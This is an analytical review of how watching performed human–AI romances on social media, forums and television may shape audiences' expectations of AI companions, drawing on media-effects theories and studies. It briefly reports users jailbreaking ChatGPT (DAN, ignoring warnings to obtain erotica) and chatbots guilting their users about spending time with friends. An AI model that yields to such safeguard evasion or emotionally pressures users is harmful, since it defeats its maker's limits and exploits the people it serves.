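# How Watching Human–AI Romance Shapes What People Expect of AI Companions

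## What people watch, and what watching is said to do

A performed relationship is a romance with a chatbot that the person involved, or a producer, shows to an audience. These romances appear in short videos, on internet forums, in newspapers and on television, and many of their followers have no chatbot partner. Researchers have mostly studied the couples. They know much less about whether watching changes what audiences expect of chatbots and consider normal, or whether the wishes it prompts influence the products.

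In *She Is in Love With ChatGPT*, the New York Times reporter Hill (2025) describes one viewer, a nursing student who goes by Ayrin online. In the summer of 2024, Ayrin was scrolling through Instagram when she came across a video of a woman asking ChatGPT to play a neglectful boyfriend. ChatGPT played along in a baritone voice and called the woman "kitten". Ayrin watched the woman's other videos. In one, the woman explained how to make the chatbot flirt and warned viewers that OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, might ban their accounts if they went too far. Ayrin, who had never used a chatbot, signed up, described the boyfriend she wanted in the settings, and was soon spending more than 20 hours a week with a character called Leo. She then began posting parts of their conversations on Reddit, where strangers asked her how they could get ChatGPT to act the same way.

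### The formats

The woman on Instagram was making influencer videos, in which people film their own relationships, often in instalments. A TikTok creator named Sarah has posted almost daily for nearly a year about Sinclair, an AI partner with several forms, including an octopus, according to Rude Vulture's *Influencer Claims She's In A Relationship With AI Octopus*. In companion forums, people with AI partners post for one another and outsiders read along. Ayrin founded one of these forums, the Reddit community MyBoyfriendIsAI, according to Oman Observer's *She fell in love with ChatGPT. Then she ghosted it*. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of the community's discussions, describes members who announce engagements and marriages and wear physical rings.

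News profiles reach people who would never open such a forum. Reporters usually interview the human partner, but Tait (2026) interviewed the chatbots for BBC Science Focus in *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners*. In November 2026, an AI boyfriend took listeners' questions live on an American radio show, in the episode *Her Boyfriend Is an AI, ChatGPT's Fake Stores* (2026). By then, the South Korean network SBS had aired *My AI Partner: Strange Love*, a six-part reality series in which three celebrities dated avatars on tablets. An AI livestreamer is a character run by a language model that broadcasts live and replies to its audience's comments. It counts as part of a performed relationship only when somebody plays out an attachment to it in front of an audience.

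Some channels show the same couples to mock them, and one viewer can easily see both kinds of video. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, interviewed 16 people who had had an AI partner as young adults. One, a 21-year-old woman, had tried Character.AI, a platform where users create characters and talk to them, after seeing a TikTok video of a girl chatting with a video-game character. She had found it interesting and funny. Later she watched videos mocking people who turn to AI for emotional support, read comments saying that nobody loved such people, and began to wonder whether what she was doing was all right. "Watching AI romance" is therefore too broad to describe her experience, and probably that of most viewers.

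Viewers also cannot always tell who is behind a video. Another woman in the same study found her platform through a TikTok clip that she remembered as a kind of advertisement, although it showed an ordinary user and her conversation. *My Dataset of Love* (2025) found many platform promotions on Chinese social media, alongside guides to making a companion. The definition of a performed relationship therefore does not require sincerity, since a staged romance may teach a viewer as much about chatbots as a heartfelt one.

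### Companions, personas and jailbreaks

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for friendship or romance, whatever its maker intended. California's law, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), comes close to this, defining a companion chatbot by its capacity to give human-like replies, meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. The law excludes customer-service bots, game characters that cannot talk about much beyond the game, and simple voice speakers, but it can include a general assistant such as ChatGPT. Many romances begin on general assistants. For *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships*, Ma, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people with AI partners and sorted the 14 platforms the interviewees had used into five general assistants, six companion apps and three role-play services. One woman listed Google's Gemini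 among hers, although the researchers found that Gemini banned companionship and blocked most role-play.

The persona is the stable character that a chatbot presents, including its name, tone, apparent feelings and limits. Tait's example is Theodore Trovato, a customised version of Anthropic's chatbot Claude and the partner of a woman in Massachusetts. His persona is a 38-year-old woodworking enthusiast with amber-brown eyes. Few people customise a chatbot this much. In May 2026, *The Rise of AI Companions*, a national survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 27% of American adult internet users had recently used a chatbot for some social or emotional purpose, which could include amusing themselves. Of these users, 28% had given the bot instructions about how to treat them, and 16% had customised its personality. The large majority were talking to the character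 the company supplied, so that default persona matters much more than the unusual ones that get filmed.

A jailbreak gets a chatbot to behave in ways its maker has tried to prevent. A famous example is DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a set of commands. Lisa Li, a Chinese student in the United States, used it to turn ChatGPT into a boyfriend before an audience that Meng (2024), in *Social Media Digest*, put at more than 910,000 followers. Jailbreaking is easily confused with customising, and Ayrin did both. She customised ChatGPT by asking for a boyfriend in a settings box that OpenAI provides. She also got it to write erotica, which OpenAI had trained its models not to do, by trying different prompts and ignoring the orange warnings that appeared on her screen.

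### Two different bonds

In 1956 the sociologists Donald Horton and Richard Wohl observed that television viewers formed attachments to people on screen that resembled their ties to family and friends, and called these attachments para-social. A parasocial relationship in their sense is lasting and one-sided. Someone who watches Sarah's videos every evening may come to feel that she knows Sarah, who has no idea this viewer exists. The University of Cambridge's *Why people form parasocial relationships* (2025) reports that the Cambridge Dictionary has since extended the word to cover a connection with an artificial intelligence.

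The wider usage hides the fact that Sinclair replies to Sarah but not to the people watching them. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), an interview study of people with AI partners, gives examples of how demanding such replies can be. When one participant mentioned plans for an evening with friends, the chatbot would say it hoped it would not be forgotten, and the participant felt guilty, as if betraying it. Another participant's chatbot asked whether her interest would last a year, two years, or until a more advanced AI came along. These users found themselves reassuring a program, which someone who only watches such a couple never has to do.

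One viewer may grow fond of Sarah and think better of women like her while remaining indifferent to Sinclair and not wanting a companion like him. Another may care little about Sarah but want the relationship she has. Studies of how attached people grow to their own chatbots recruit neither kind of viewer, so they can't show how the two differ. In live formats, audiences can sometimes interact with the companion as well as watch. The radio listeners who questioned the Irish-accented boyfriend got answers, so they had a short exchange with another person's partner.

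### What can change in a viewer

Watching might change what a viewer expects a chatbot to do. The woman who saw the TikTok clip that resembled an advertisement came away believing the app was for relationships. That belief about a product is separate from her personal attitude, which is what she thinks of a practice, and from her beliefs about other people. Her perceived descriptive norm is what she believes others do, and her perceived injunctive norm is what she believes they approve of.

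Watching can change how common people think AI romance is without changing how they feel about it. In 2026 an Ohio TikTok creator named Kirsten told her followers that another shopper at a supermarket had shown her an AI boyfriend on her phone. In her caption, Kirsten wrote that she had never thought she would see it "out in the wild" (Chaundy, 2026, *Ohio Influencer Describes Kroger Encounter With Woman Claiming 'AI Boyfriend'*). A follower who finds the story absurd might still conclude that AI romance is more common than she had thought, while disliking it as much as before.

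At one stage, the 21-year-old whom Chen and Hiniker interviewed was chatting with her companion from the time she woke until she fell asleep, and she thought it helped her with her worries. She gathered from the mocking videos and the comments under them that other people disapproved, and she then began to doubt her own conduct. A participant in *My Dataset of Love* expected public opinion to have a favorable influence if it changed. The public did not yet widely accept AI romance, the participant thought, but acceptance would become more likely if the consensus shifted. This was one person's forecast, and nobody had yet seen it happen.

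It is hard to establish whether a viewer's new estimate is accurate. In the Elon University survey, 9% of the social and emotional users had used a chatbot for romantic chat in the previous six months, or between 2% and 3% of adult internet users. *Singing, dancing and getting dumped by AI on South Korean TV* (2026), a New York Times article republished by The Straits Times, reported that at least one in five Americans say they have had romantic interactions with a chatbot at some point. Differences in the period and wording may explain much of the gap. Until someone explains it, a viewer who guesses 10% after a month of videos could be guessing much too high or too low. Researchers can measure whether watching changes the guess much more easily than whether it makes the guess more accurate.

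### The feedback claim

The feedback claim connects these changes in viewers to changes in chatbots. It has four links:

1. Watching performed relationships changes what viewers expect of chatbots and the norms they perceive.
2. The new expectations and norms become demand for a particular persona.
3. Companies respond to that demand.
4. Users copy the persona, or force it by jailbreaking.

Other people can then watch these copies. Ayrin's story follows most of this pattern. She watched other people with AI companions, wanted one herself, copied what she saw and posted instructions for others. An OpenAI spokeswoman told Hill that the company was paying attention to interactions like hers as it continued to shape the chatbot's behaviour. Ayrin later dropped Leo, but other people still had the instructions she had shared. Her case shows that watching can lead someone through these steps, but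 not how many people go through them.

An experiment would be the best evidence for link 1. Researchers would show videos of a couple to a random half of a group and something unrelated to the rest, then ask everyone, ideally some weeks later, about their expectations, their attitudes and both kinds of norm. Comparing regions that a programme reached at different times could be nearly as good. Interviews with users are weaker evidence. In the study by Ma and colleagues, 16 of the 17 people began out of curiosity, but that figure combines those drawn by the technology with those drawn by seeing others interact with AI on social media. Both this study and Chen and Hiniker's also included only people who had gone on to have an AI partner. They left out everyone who saw the same videos and scrolled past, so neither can show how likely watching is to lead to having an AI partner.

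Demand for a persona (link 2) is more specific than interest in chatbots. To show it, viewers would have to choose or request a character like the one they had watched more often than similar people who had not watched. One man told Chen and Hiniker that it all started with a YouTube video in which the entertainer Brittany Broski tried out characters on Character.AI, including the President of the United States. He ended up in a romance on a different platform. The video introduced him to a kind of product, but it would be hard to trace his eventual partner to anything in it.

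Similarities between personas are poor evidence that people copy the human–AI romances they watch. Ayrin instructed Leo to be "dominant, possessive and protective". Theodore's description of himself also begins with "possessive" and "protective", and a tattoo artist who heard Sinclair speak during Sarah's television appearance thought he sounded possessive too. But Ayrin had come from online fan fiction, her husband compared Leo's messages to an erotic novel, and Theodore's partner told Tait that she had never set out to create a companion. All three characters could have come from romance fiction rather than from watching other people's AI relationships.

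Useful evidence for link 3 would be company documents, testimony, or a product change that the company itself attributes to users' requests. Timing alone proves little, because companies have other reasons to change their products. Giada Pistilli, an ethicist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Hill that allowing erotic chat is an excellent way to hook users, and that would be true even if nobody had made videos about chatbot boyfriends. Companies also face legal pressure. California requires operators to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours by default, that the chatbot is not human. The OpenAI spokeswoman's remark about paying attention is equally consistent with plans to restrict romance or to sell it.

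Companies also influence spectators. *Technically Love* (2026) examined 3,292 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2025 in which people disclosed their own AI romances, and found that discussion had shifted from experiences of intimacy towards platform rules, technical instability and psychological consequences. People who followed these posts would have learned as much about company decisions as about love. If spectators want what companies offer, it may therefore be because the companies shaped their expectations.

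Copying (link 4) is easier to trace because the wording of prompts and the dates of posts can be compared. Hill describes Scott, a software engineer from Cleveland who had previously had a companion called Sarina on the app Replika. By 2023 he had ChatGPT playing Sarina while it helped him with code, but he avoided sexual conversation for fear of losing a tool he needed at work. He tried sexual conversation after seeing Ayrin's posts. Scott already had the persona and apparently the inclination. The posts seem to have changed his sense of the risk, so he reached link 4 with little help from link 2.

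Any of the links can hold while the next fails. Viewers may decide that AI romance is common and want no part of it, or want a persona that no company will offer. Links 3 and 4 partly work against each other, because users have more reason to jailbreak a model when the company refuses to supply the persona they want. For example, OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to withhold sexual material, and the more than 50,000 members of the Reddit community where Ayrin first posted traded methods for getting it to produce that material. A surge in jailbreaking can therefore indicate strong demand that the company has not met.

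## Theories of how watching changes what seems normal

The theories that could explain link 1 of the feedback claim, in which watching changes viewers' expectations and perceived norms, are older than companion apps. Sociologists and psychologists developed them while studying radio hosts, television violence, prejudice and riots. The theories differ on what people learn from a screen, so they predict different outcomes for someone who spends a month watching Sarah and her AI octopus.

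### Attachment and imitation

Horton and Wohl's account of parasocial bonds begins with a host who talks on air as if to one person. The viewer responds in her head as she would to an acquaintance. Because the host returns regularly and behaves the same way each time, she builds up a past with him and comes to feel that she knows him. In *Parasoziale Interaktion*, a German review of the theory, Hippel (2003) notes that Horton and Wohl saw performer and audience as adjusting to each other, although the viewer can withdraw at any time.

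One of their examples was a romance, the radio show *Lonesome Gal*, which first aired in Dayton, Ohio, in October 1947, according to Bowling Green State University's *Lonesome Gal Radio Show Collection*. Between love songs and commercials, the host, Jean King, spoke of her loneliness and her affection for the listener, who was usually a man. "Your lonesome gal loves you better than anybody in the world," she told everyone who tuned in, as TIME reported in *Radio*.

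On this account, regular viewers of Sarah's videos come to trust her and hope her relationship goes well, so her example might influence them more than a stranger's would. The account doesn't imply that they will think many people have an AI partner.

Albert Bandura's social learning theory, which he later renamed social cognitive theory, directly addresses how people copy others. *Social Cognitive Theory of Mass Communication* (Bandura, 2001) divides learning by observation into four processes. A viewer has to notice what someone does, remember it in a usable form, work out how to do it herself, and have a reason to do it. She might remember a video as a rule, such as "tell the chatbot who to be", then try it and adjust her wording until the replies resemble what she saw.

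The fourth process matters most for AI romance, because people do not do everything they learn. Bandura names three kinds of incentive: what happens to people when they try something, what they have seen happen to others, and whether they would approve of themselves for doing it. In his experiments of the early 1960s with Dorothea and Sheila Ross, children who had watched an adult attack an inflatable doll later imitated the attack. Seeing the adult rewarded or punished affected whether they copied it, according to AURA Lab's *Social Cognitive Theory*. Viewers who think they resemble Sarah should therefore become more willing to try an AI partner if she seems happy and her followers admire her, and less willing if people jeer at her.

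Bandura points out that people who see new behaviour punished learn the behaviour along with the reason to avoid it. Viewers of a clip that mocks a woman can therefore still learn what to type if her prompt is shown on screen.

Viewers can also learn a general pattern from several examples and use it to produce something new, which Bandura calls abstract modelling. Someone who has watched a dozen AI boyfriends may form an idea of how an AI boyfriend talks and then ask for one who matches none of them exactly. This theory comes closest to explaining link 2, the demand for a particular persona. But if viewers learn this way, comparing the wording of their prompts will miss much of the copying.

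Bandura adds that media can influence people indirectly, by leading them to communities that encourage and guide them. The Reddit forums where Ayrin answered strangers' questions could be such communities for someone who arrived from an Instagram video.

### Judging what is common and what others approve of

George Gerbner, a communication researcher, was more interested in what viewers come to believe about the world than in what they copy. He argued that television tells similar stories over and over, and that people who watch a lot of it absorb its picture of how much crime there is or who does which jobs, then use that picture to judge real life. Gerbner called this cultivation. Applied to AI romance, the theory predicts that heavy viewers will overestimate how many people have AI partners, whether or not they like the idea.

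Cultivation researchers typically compared the beliefs of heavy and light viewers. Such comparisons alone can't show whether viewing caused the beliefs, since the two groups may already have differed. Bandura also thought researchers should measure what people watch rather than their total hours. His objection is stronger now than when a few networks broadcast to everyone, because two people can each spend three hours on TikTok and see almost none of the same videos. A sensible test of the effects of watching AI romance would count the videos about it that each person watches.

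Viewers do not always assume that their neighbours behave like the characters on screen. The Association for Psychological Science describes research on a film whose characters reported corruption. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, viewers did not conclude that people around them were reporting more corruption, even where reporting had increased. They kept their own reports private, as people can just as easily do with an AI romance, and believed that most local corruption still went unreported.

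Tankard and Paluck's *Norm Perception as a Vehicle for Social Change* (2016) identifies three sources from which people work out what is typical or desirable: the behaviour of individuals, summaries of what a group does, and signals from institutions. For AI romance, these could be Sarah's videos, a headline about how many Americans have had romantic exchanges with a chatbot, and SBS's decision to broadcast its dating show. A source's influence depends partly on a person's relationship to it, so viewers who feel close to Sarah may take her behaviour as a guide to what people like them do.

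These estimates can change quickly. Prentice and Paluck (2020) compare perceived norms to hypotheses that people keep testing against what they see. For example, a hotel guest can judge whether other guests reuse their towels by looking at the piles on the housekeeping cart. People may also respond to how a norm is changing. *Change behaviors by changing perception of normal* (Martinovich, 2017) reports research by the Stanford psychologist Gregg Sparkman and colleagues, who found that telling people about such a change can help them take up behaviour that is still uncommon. A viewer who knows that few people date chatbots might therefore still respond to the message that more and more people are doing so.

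The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow provided that enough others follow it and enough others think they should. Learning that AI romance is common will not change the behavior of a viewer who objects to it on principle, because her preference does not depend on other people. To predict the effects of watching, researchers need to know both what viewers believe about others and whether those beliefs affect what viewers prefer to do.

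### Getting to know a group through a screen

In 1954 the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that people lose prejudice against a group when they get to know its members under the right conditions. Schiappa, Gregg and Hewes (2005), in *The Parasocial Contact Hypothesis*, proposed that getting to know them on television can have the same effect. *Indirect and mediated contact* (2023) distinguishes parasocial contact, in which someone only observes members of the group, from computer-mediated contact, in which people communicate online. Watching Sarah is parasocial contact, while asking Ayrin a question on Reddit and getting an answer is computer-mediated contact.

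According to Schiappa and colleagues, the viewer first has to see enough of the characters to form a distinct opinion of each: how they are likely to behave, whether she would want them as friends, and how much they resemble her. If she comes to like or respect them, this clashes with her low opinion of their group. She can resolve the clash by coming to see the group as more varied, with fewer faults than she had imagined.

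This should happen when viewers repeatedly see varied, likeable and clearly identifiable members of the group, but not when they find those people unpleasant, unreliable or totally unlike themselves. Schiappa and colleagues expected the strongest effect among viewers who knew few members of the group in person, and Schiappa (2023) says more generally that the less real-world contact people have, the more they depend on the media. Beliefs that form part of someone's identity are harder to change. For example, a person whose religion teaches that marriage is between human beings may find it easier to ignore a likeable couple than to change her mind.

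The hypothesis predicts that someone who knows nobody with an AI partner will become less prejudiced against people who have one after watching several likeable examples. Watching Sarah alone would probably not be enough, because contact changes a stereotype only if viewers regard the person as typical of the group. Viewers can easily like a woman whose boyfriend is an octopus and still treat her as an exception. The prediction also covers only personal attitudes, so a viewer could lose all her prejudice and still believe that AI romance is rare.

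### When people laugh at the couple

Suppose a viewer has come to like Sarah and then reads hundreds of comments ridiculing her. The contact hypothesis predicts that the viewer will become less prejudiced against women like Sarah, because she likes one of them. Social learning theory predicts that she will avoid an AI romance herself, because she has seen Sarah ridiculed for having one publicly. Both predictions could be true of the same viewer. The feedback claim would then fail at link 2, but a researcher who measured only attitudes would count the result as support for the claim.

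The ridicule might also stop the viewer from liking Sarah in the first place. Schiappa and colleagues suspected that their viewers warmed to gay characters partly because straight people on the programmes responded well to them, but they did not test this. Online, other people's responses often appear directly below the video. An experiment could show all viewers the same couple, with admiring comments for half of them and jeering comments for the rest.

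Cultivation leads to a different prediction. Mocking clips are also about AI couples, so a person who watches many of them should overestimate the number of such couples about as much as a fan does. She would think that plenty of people have AI partners (a higher perceived descriptive norm) and that nearly everyone disapproves (a lower perceived injunctive norm). McDonald and Crandall (2015) review evidence that the two kinds of norm influence people differently, and that people feel more inner conflict over whether to conform when the norm concerns approval. By Bicchieri's reasoning, mockery could encourage a viewer who only wants to know that she would not be the only one, but it would deter a viewer who needs approval.

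### A worked example with invented numbers

A small change in what people believe about one another can have large effects or none. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) used a simple model to show why. A person's threshold is the proportion of others who must do something before she will do it too. Let r(t) be the proportion who have joined in by time t, and let F(x) be the proportion of people whose threshold is x or lower. Then r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], and the process stops when F(r) = r.

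Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only the first person would riot. Newspapers would describe the two crowds very differently, although they are almost identical.

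In an invented example, 2 of 100 people accept AI romance whatever anyone else thinks. Another 10 accept it if they believe at least 5% of people do, 10 more if they believe at least 10% do, and the remaining 78 only if they believe at least 50% do. Everyone then sees a feed that makes acceptance look more common than it is.

| Stage | Believed acceptance | People who accept |
|---|---|---|
| Before the feed, with accurate beliefs | 2% | 2 |
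| The feed inflates beliefs | 6% | 12 |
| People learn the true figure | 12% | 22 |
| Beliefs remain accurate | 22% | 22 |

Without the feed, acceptance would have stayed at 2%. A single exaggeration is enough to raise it to 12%, and when people learn that 12% now accept AI romance, acceptance rises to 22%. It then stays there, although nobody is mistaken any longer. But if the new acceptors keep quiet, as the viewers of the corruption film did, everyone may go on believing that the figure is 6%, and acceptance will stay at 12%.

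Small differences in people's thresholds can change the result. If the first 10 people need 7% instead of 5%, the same feed changes nobody's mind and acceptance stays at 2. If three of those 10 need 15%, acceptance rises to 9 and stops, one short of what the next group needs. It would be hard to distinguish these populations with an opinion survey. Acceptance can also fall, assuming people can change their minds back. If a run of mocking videos convinced people at the 22% stage that only 4% accept AI romance, both groups of 10 would stop accepting it.

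Attachment to a performer could have the same effect as a misleading feed. Granovetter accounted for friends' greater influence by counting each friend more than once. If a viewer felt so close to the 2 original acceptors that she counted each of them three times, she would respond as if 6 people out of 104, or 5.8%, accepted AI romance. That would exceed a 5% threshold even if she knew the true figure was 2%.

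Granovetter took thresholds as given, but the other theories suggest where they might come from. Liking a couple, or seeing them happy, could lower a viewer's threshold, while cultivation and norm perception concern her estimate of how many others have already accepted AI romance. The example depends on how many people she thinks approve, so a feed that only made AI couples look numerous would have no effect unless viewers took numbers as a sign of approval.

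### How well the theories fit a chatbot

People who watch Sarah and Sinclair learn about women like Sarah, much as television viewers who watch a gay couple learn about gay men, but they also learn what a machine will say. Bandura's theory covers both kinds of learning, since viewers can pick up rules about how a product behaves as readily as rules about how people behave. The contact hypothesis mainly covers learning about people. Schiappa and colleagues argue that people react to fictional characters much as they do to real people, so viewers may well warm to Sinclair. But contact reduces prejudice by showing that members of a group are not what the viewer assumed, and Sinclair's behaviour is weak evidence about other chatbots because Sarah can tell him how to behave.

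Sarah can also ask for a better line and leave out a dull one, and people who post about their companions choose what to show. Viewers who take the clips as a fair sample will expect a chatbot to be wittier and more consistent than it is. This makes cultivation a more plausible account of expectations, because it concerns this kind of gap between the screen and the world, but it weakens the case for parasocial contact. A meta-analysis that Schiappa and colleagues cite found a strong association between parasocial contact and how realistic the characters seemed, and a viewer who suspects that Sarah wrote Sinclair's lines has less reason to revise her opinion of anyone. That suspicion is less of a problem for Horton and Wohl's theory, since *Lonesome Gal* was a performance too.

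King's listeners could not get a Lonesome Gal of their own who would answer them, but someone who watches Sarah can have a similar partner within minutes. This easy access strengthens Bandura's account of copying, in which observed rewards motivate people who think they could get the same result by doing the same thing. It limits cultivation, because the viewer can compare the videos with her own chatbot, and a boring evening with it may reverse the effect of weeks of watching. Horton and Wohl's theory still covers her bond with Sarah, but not her bond with her own companion.

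Perceived norms should have more influence on whether people admit to an AI romance than on whether they start one, because companion apps are easy to try in private. Granovetter's model applies to choices that become more or less attractive depending on how many other people make them. Trying an app in private hardly depends on that, and a curious viewer may do it while believing that everyone would disapprove. Telling a friend about the companion, or wearing a ring for it, depends on other people much more.

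## Experiments and natural experiments on television audiences

Researchers have tested parts of these theories on television and radio audiences. They decide who watches what in an experiment, while in a natural experiment they use a difference in viewing that they did not create, such as a channel being more popular in one city than in another. The audiences in these studies saw gay men, a comedian in women's clothes and pregnant teenagers on television, or listened to a radio drama about two hostile villages. Nobody watched a couple like Sarah and Sinclair, so the results apply to AI romance only by analogy. They are still relevant to link 1 of the feedback claim because they show how much a broadcast can change people's opinions of a group and their sense of what is normal.

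### Getting to know a group by watching

Schiappa and colleagues tested the parasocial contact hypothesis in three studies of American college students. In 2003, students on a course about the television drama *Six Feet Under* watched ten episodes over five weeks and did not discuss the show in class until the study was over. Its characters include a gay couple, David, a deferential and closeted funeral director, and Keith, an assertive and openly gay police officer. The students rated five statements about gay men, such as that sex between men is "just plain wrong", with higher scores meaning less prejudice. Among students who had never seen the series, the average score was 19.1 before the viewings (56 students) and 21.4 afterwards (126 students). Their attitudes to lesbians hardly changed, which suggests that they had not simply become more tolerant of everyone.

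This study had no control group, so something else during those five weeks could have changed the students' minds. The students had also chosen to take a course about the programme. The statistical test treated the earlier average as exact, although it came from only 56 people, which made the result look more certain than it was.

The second study was much stronger. The researchers randomly divided 160 students into four groups. Two groups watched three episodes of *Queer Eye for the Straight Guy*, a reality series in which five gay men make over a straight man, and two did not. One viewing group and one non-viewing group answered questions about gay men at least two weeks beforehand as well as at the viewing session, so that the researchers could check whether the first questionnaire affected later answers. They detected no effect. Among students questioned only once, viewers averaged 55.9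 and non-viewers 48.7 on a longer version of the prejudice scale. The gap is about half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores are spread.

Viewers also changed their beliefs about what gay men are like. Students rated gay men in general on 30 traits, such as "affectionate" and "assertive". Between the two questionnaires, viewers' ratings changed by a total of 30.5 points, compared with 8.4 for non-viewers. The researchers added up changes in either direction, so the total measures how much the students' beliefs changed, but not whether they became more flattering. Ratings of straight men changed about equally in both groups.

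In the third study, 61 students watched a stand-up show by Eddie Izzard, who performed in women's clothes and talked about transvestites, or heard a lecture on public speaking. Viewers' attitudes towards male transvestites improved from 41.5 to 47.5, while the other students' attitudes stayed at about 43. In this study and the *Queer Eye* experiment, viewers answered the final questions soon after watching, and the researchers did not check whether the changes lasted. Some students may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

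Evidence is mixed on whether viewers changed their minds because they liked or respected the people on screen. *Queer Eye* viewers who found the presenters more likeable, competent and similar to themselves changed somewhat more, with correlations of about 0.3. Viewers who liked Izzard had better attitudes towards transvestites after the show, but their attitudes had not improved more than other viewers'. Perhaps the students who were already tolerant enjoyed Izzard more. Viewers who felt they could predict how the person on screen would behave did not change more than others in any of the studies.

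The evidence only weakly supports the prediction that television matters most to people with little in-person contact with the group portrayed. *Queer Eye* viewers without close gay friends or colleagues changed more than those who had them (6.6 points versus 4.1), but the difference was barely statistically significant on a test that looked for an effect in only one direction. The *Six Feet Under* study found no such pattern.

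Later research suggests that contact through the media has a real but modest effect on prejudice. *Meta-Analysis on Mediated Contact and Prejudice* combined 79 results from 21,857 people. Positive contact reduced prejudice, with an average correlation of −0.23, which means it accounted for about 5% of the variation in prejudice. Negative contact increased prejudice, with a correlation of 0.31. The two effects did not differ significantly in strength, so videos that mock people with AI partners might harm viewers' attitudes about as much as sympathetic ones improve them.

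The same analysis found no significant difference according to how long people watched. This fits poorly with the idea that viewers need repeated exposure, and a few short videos may be enough. Duration could still matter, since a real difference may have been too small to detect.

Online contact appears to have a smaller effect. *Does Digital Intergroup Contact Reduce Prejudice?* (Pereira da Costa, Bierwiaczonek and Bianchi, 2024) combined 88 samples with 9,385 people and found an average difference of a quarter of a standard deviation. That is about half the size of a correlation of 0.23, which corresponds to nearly half a standard deviation if the groups compared are of equal size. Direct digital contact had a larger effect than indirect contact, so people who asked Ayrin questions on Reddit may have changed their opinion of women like her more than people who only read the answers.

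### A radio drama in Rwanda

All these studies measured personal attitudes. Paluck (2009), in *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, also measured perceived norms in a year-long experiment in Rwanda, ten years after the 1994 genocide.

The programme was *Musekeweya*, or *New Dawn*, a radio soap opera about two communities. Their story resembles that of Rwanda's Hutus and Tutsis, whom the writers could not mention directly because of censorship. One community attacks the other, and a boy and a girl from opposite sides fall in love and start a youth coalition for peace. Some characters explain the causes of violence and the symptoms of trauma to one another. The programme tried to influence listeners both by teaching them facts and by showing them how people like themselves behave.

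Paluck chose 12 communities, including two of genocide survivors and two of the Twa minority, and matched them in pairs. In each pair, she randomly assigned one community to hear *New Dawn* and the other to hear a soap opera about health. She selected 40 adults at random from each community, 480 in all. Every month, research assistants visited with a portable stereo and played four 20-minute episodes. People listened in groups, as they normally did, and shared drinks. *New Dawn* was also on national radio, so Paluck asked the health groups not to listen to it for a year and promised them the tapes afterwards. If some listened anyway, her results would underestimate its effect.

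At the end of the year, interviewers read out statements and participants showed how strongly they agreed by pointing to one of four circles. *New Dawn* had almost no effect on personal beliefs. Its listeners were no more likely than the health groups to believe that violence builds gradually, that bystanders share responsibility for it, or that marriage between groups helps bring peace. They were slightly less likely to believe that people can recover from trauma, the opposite of what the programme taught.

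The statements about norms produced different results. *New Dawn* listeners were more likely to reject the idea that they should tell their children to marry within their own group, even though they had not become more convinced that mixed marriages bring peace. The programme lowered the chance of giving children that advice to roughly 40% for someone who would otherwise have had an even chance of giving it. Listeners also became more likely to think that people should speak up when they disagree and should talk about painful experiences, and less likely to call it naive to trust others.

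The programme also seems to have affected what people would say in public. In private interviews, both groups reported the same high level of mistrust in their communities. When researchers raised the subject in front of neighbours, 39% of the comments in the health groups were flat denials that any mistrust existed, compared with 7% in the *New Dawn* groups.

Paluck then gave every community a stereo and a set of tapes, and researchers quietly recorded how people decided to share them. Usually someone proposed handing everything to the local authority. People raised seven dissenting opinions across the six *New Dawn* communities, compared with one across the six health communities. Some of the *New Dawn* dissenters argued that the group should manage the stereo itself. Because the participants thought the research was over, they had little reason to perform for the researchers. But the comparison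 rests on only six pairs of communities and a handful of remarks.

Paluck concluded that the drama had changed perceived norms and behaviour but not personal beliefs. Her measures give stronger evidence that listeners changed their views of how people should behave than that they changed their estimates of what their neighbours were like. One of her norm statements was about the advice participants gave their own children, and another was about whether "we should keep quiet" when we disagree. People could answer both by giving their own opinion, without judging what others thought. The statement that most clearly described other people was "There is mistrust in my community", and the two groups answered it almost identically.

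The group discussions also give some support for a change in norms. In the *New Dawn* groups, 27% of comments on why mixed marriages bring peace mentioned the example such couples set for families and communities, compared with 6% in the health groups. One person described wedding guests who see the couple's families unite and are inspired to reconcile. Paluck also found that listeners felt more empathy for real prisoners, survivors, poor people and leaders, although the difference was small (3.52 against 3.41 on the four-point scale).

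Listening together may have been essential to the effect of *New Dawn*. People who hear a programme in a group also learn how others react to it, and Paluck's listeners laughed, cried out and encouraged the characters. Both sets of communities listened in groups, so the experiment shows that the programme's content made a difference, but not whether it would have made the same difference to someone listening alone.

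### Did *16 and Pregnant* lower teenage births?

Contact studies and the Rwandan experiment don't show whether viewers copy what they see. Research on MTV's reality show *16 and Pregnant*, whose effects economists dispute, comes closer to showing this, because many viewers were teenagers who could have become pregnant themselves. The show began in June 2009 and followed girls through the last months of pregnancy and the first months of motherhood. Kearney and Levine (2014), in *Media Influences on Social Outcomes*, estimated that it reduced teenage births by 4.3% over the next 18 months, which would account for 24% of the fall in US teenage births during that period.

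The researchers used MTV's popularity in each local television market during the year before the show began to predict how many people there would watch it. They did not simply compare places where many and few people watched, because teenagers who worried about pregnancy might have been more likely both to watch the show and to avoid pregnancy. MTV's earlier popularity served as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects how many people watch but should not affect births in any other way. If the show reduced births, they should have fallen faster where MTV was already popular, but only after the show began.

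The method assumes that, without the show, teenage births would have changed at similar rates in places where MTV was popular and places where it was not. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. Researchers cannot test it directly, so they check whether births changed at similar rates before the show began. In *Does Reality TV Induce Real Effects?* (2016), Kearney and Levine acknowledged that births had already begun to decline slightly faster where MTV was popular. They argued that this earlier difference was not statistically significant and that there was a distinct further drop when the show began.

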